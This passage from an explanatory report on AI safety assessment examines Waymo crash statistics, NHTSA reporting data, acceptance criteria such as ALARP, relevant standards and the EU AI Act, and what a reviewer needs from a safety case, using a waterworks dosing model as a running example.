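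That figure concerns injuries per crash, and the effect on injuries per mile is smaller. In the IIHS data, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Six of those 31 caused an injury or had unknown severity, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If that proportion had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, Waymo's rate of these crashes would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

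The choice of human benchmark can matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS counted 1.27. Waymo's figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes are never reported to police, but without it the figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to busy districts. They also count Waymo's own crashes differently. Waymo's count gives 0.67 per million miles, and IIHS's gives 0.31. The two comparisons are each internally consistent and give reductions of 90% and 76%, respectively. An analyst who compared Waymo's 0.67 with IIHS's 1.27 would get a reduction of only 47%.

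Another common mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo calculates that the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure.

### What the crash statistics show about deaths

IIHS found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles, which would be about 1.1 times in 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of driving that far without being involved in a fatal crash.

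Waymo has since driven over five times as far, but it doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. About three of its crashes involved serious injury or worse, so at most about three were fatal. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal involvements in the same 271 million miles. If Waymo had one fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human rate, but with two it would be 2.3, slightly above.

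One disputed case could therefore change the conclusion. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's published comparison does not cover Dallas, but a crash like this would normally count under a rule that includes crashes regardless of fault. That rule is fair if it is also applied to the human figures, but it makes the result a poor measure of how well the software drives.

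Critics have focused on this lack of evidence. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objected to Waymo's suggestion that it was already saving lives. He estimated that at its rate then of about 50,000 paid rides a week, Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a fatality to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. Waymo has since grown, so that estimate is out of date, but the objection remains valid until Waymo publishes a comparison for deaths.

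A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's ride-hail drivers. It concluded that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but 1.5 times the drivers' rate of crashes causing death or serious injury. In a reply, the newsletter Changing Lanes points out that one incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, chance variation alone means the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. The report makes a stronger point in comparing Waymo with professional drivers, who may well be safer than average. Waymo responds that no public data on such drivers covers a wide enough range of crashes.

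Others question the figures because Waymo does the analysis itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the figures, but an expert it interviewed conceded that they would be more credible if someone else produced them, and said that nobody had done so. IIHS has now done part of the analysis, but still uses Waymo's mileage data.

### Crash reports and incident databases

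Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. The order serves mainly to find defects. It doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone can't provide a crash rate. Espeland (2026) of NHTSA presented statistics from the reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* and noted that they were not safety claims.

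The number of reports also far exceeds the number of serious crashes. IIHS started with 1,692 records, which came to 977 incidents after it removed duplicates. It then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, which left 736 with usable descriptions. Only 159 of these were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for one record per crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and monthly mileage by location from every operator. NHTSA had already raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so later counts are hard to compare with earlier ones.

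Jang found other ways the same database can be misread. Selecting crashes with no driver or operator gives 456 incidents from 2021 to 2024, and 455 of them are Waymo's, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, because companies tow any automated vehicle that can't resume driving by itself.

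The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. Data on the point of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these. An analyst who relies on the descriptions may therefore adopt the company's view of the crash.

General incident databases are even less closely tied to how much a system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided autonomous-vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database by the miles driven in California. The raw count rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles, which the paper compares with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. It warns that the incidents include near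 misses and come from several jurisdictions, while the miles come only from California. The human figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles, so the comparison also uses the wrong unit.

Crash counts miss dangerous behaviour that ends without a crash, such as when a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Austin in January 2026. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year. An operator should count these incidents per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses, because they happen often enough to reveal a problem before a child is hurt.

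The Standing General Order covers only road vehicles. A waterworks would have to keep its own record, counting storms as well as failures. Several waterworks using the same model would collect evidence faster by sharing their records, but ten waterworks in the same storm are closer to one trial than to ten because their results are not independent.

### Three acceptance criteria

After checking the estimate, the analyst compares it with an acceptance criterion. One criterion is a fixed maximum rate, which aviation sets for each failure condition. Another requires the system to be at least as safe as the people it replaces. A third, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), comes from British safety law and requires the owner to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

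In a hypothetical example, a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles a year and causes an estimated 1.0 deaths, with an upper bound of 1.6. Human drivers would cause 2.2 over the same distance. Driving more slowly at night would prevent 0.4 deaths a year and cost €3 million. At €6 million per death, the benefit is €2.4 million, so the measure would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if the regulator regards a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the limit is €7.2 million. The measure costs less than that, so the company has to adopt it.

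The waterworks' improved model, by contrast, causes an estimated 0.05 outbreaks a year, more than the 0.02 that experienced operators would cause by dosing by hand. Returning to manual dosing would cost €400,000 a year and prevent 0.03 outbreaks, or 0.6 cases of illness at 20 cases per outbreak.

| Criterion | Driverless fleet | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Fails: 1.0 deaths a year, target 0.5 | Passes: 0.05 outbreaks a year, target 0.1 |
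| At least as safe as people | Passes: upper bound 1.6, human drivers 2.2 | Fails: 0.05, operators 0.02 |
| ALARP | Fails until the fleet slows down at night | Passes if no cheaper measure exists |

A fixed target is the easiest to check and doesn't become looser when human drivers get worse. But a strict target for a rare event may be impossible to verify. Whoever sets the target also has to specify whether it applies to the best estimate or to the upper bound. A fleet with a best estimate of 0.4 and an upper bound of 0.9 would meet a target of 0.5 only if the target applied to the best estimate.

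The human comparison is useful because it measures what would happen without the system. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting for better ones. However, the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below that average doesn't make a system safe. Waymo uses the comparison as a check after deployment and applies separate criteria before it releases software. An average can also hide risk that has moved from one group to another. A fleet that halved deaths among car occupants but doubled them among cyclists could pass, although cyclists would have good reason to object.

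Unlike the other two criteria, ALARP accounts for what the owner could still do to reduce the risk. However, a high risk can pass if every remedy is expensive, so regulators often combine ALARP with an upper limit. This combination is the most defensible choice for most physical systems because the limit protects the people most at risk, and ALARP gives the owner a reason to keep reducing the risk after meeting the limit.

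All of these criteria need a total as well as a rate. IIHS notes that robotaxis could reduce or reverse their benefit by adding traffic. A fleet with a crash rate 82% below the human rate could drive about five miles for every human mile it replaced and still cause fewer crashes. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train, almost every mile adds risk.

### Standards and law

Current standards for AI components mostly specify what to measure and leave analysts to choose the acceptable value. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in functions that protect people from equipment, and contains the scheme described earlier for classifying components by their role in a safety function. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance but no binding requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this guidance into requirements.

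ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. It covers harm from insufficient outputs as well as from faults. Engineers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements.

NIST has announced a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), gives examples such as plant monitors that detect changes "outside verified regions of validity" and vehicles with deterministic fail-safe controllers. It promises measurable steps but contains no numerical targets, and NIST is still collecting suggestions.

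The EU AI Act is the only one of these documents with the force of law. Its high-risk category includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers must estimate the risks, test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand, and declare its accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. For cars and aircraft, the Act largely leaves the requirements to separate legislation.

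| Document | What the analyst has to quantify | Sets an acceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Performance of the component and of the safeguards around it | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Error rates under the vehicle's operating conditions; coverage of those conditions by the data | No |
| NIST profile (concept note) | Nothing yet; probably the limits within which tests support the system | No |
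| EU AI Act | Risks, accuracy, and test results against thresholds set in advance | No; the provider has to justify what remains |

The table omits TS 22440 because its final requirements may differ from the drafts. A company could comply with all of these documents and still have to justify its own risk threshold. The waterworks, for instance, could set this at one serious underestimate a year or one in ten years, and a regulator would have to judge its reasons.

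### What a reviewer needs from a safety case

Companies usually present those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. In its approach, a government body or an accredited third party checks that the case is complete and consistent, that the evidence is authentic, and that the safeguards still work.

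Lee and colleagues explain why a safety case for AI can quickly become outdated. Traditional cases assume that the assured design stays fixed until the next certification, but an AI application may depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want developers to update the case with monitoring results and keep a separate version for each change.

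For the reviewer to be able to repeat the analysis, the case should contain:

1. The claim, with a number, a unit of use and a level of confidence.
2. The exact software version, sensors and operational design domain.
3. The scenarios and the calculation that lead from wrong outputs to harm.
4. The raw counts of events and of use, including who collected them and which cases they excluded.
5. The assumptions, and how much the result changes if each is wrong.
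6. The evidence against the claim, such as incidents, near misses and inconclusive tests.
7. The acceptance criterion and the reasons for choosing it.
8. The changes that would invalidate the case, and the person who has to act on them.

Suppose the waterworks wants to remove its fixed rule, which requires at least 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre in muddy water, and let the retrained model set the dose in storms. The safety case claims, with 95% confidence, that unsafe water will reach the mains less than once in ten years. The evidence is 36 storms without a serious underestimate and 60 drills, with operators closing the valve too late in one of every six.

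A reviewer can check this claim in a few minutes. After 36 storms without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 8% per storm, or 0.96 serious underestimates a year. One in six of these would reach the town, or about one every six years, so the evidence doesn't support the claim. The works would need 59 storms without a failure, which means about two more years of data. If the operators' true failure rate were 27%, which the 60 drills can't rule out, the works would need 96 storms. It could shorten the wait by testing the model on recorded storms that were not in its training data. Until then, the reviewer should approve the model only with the fixed rule in place.
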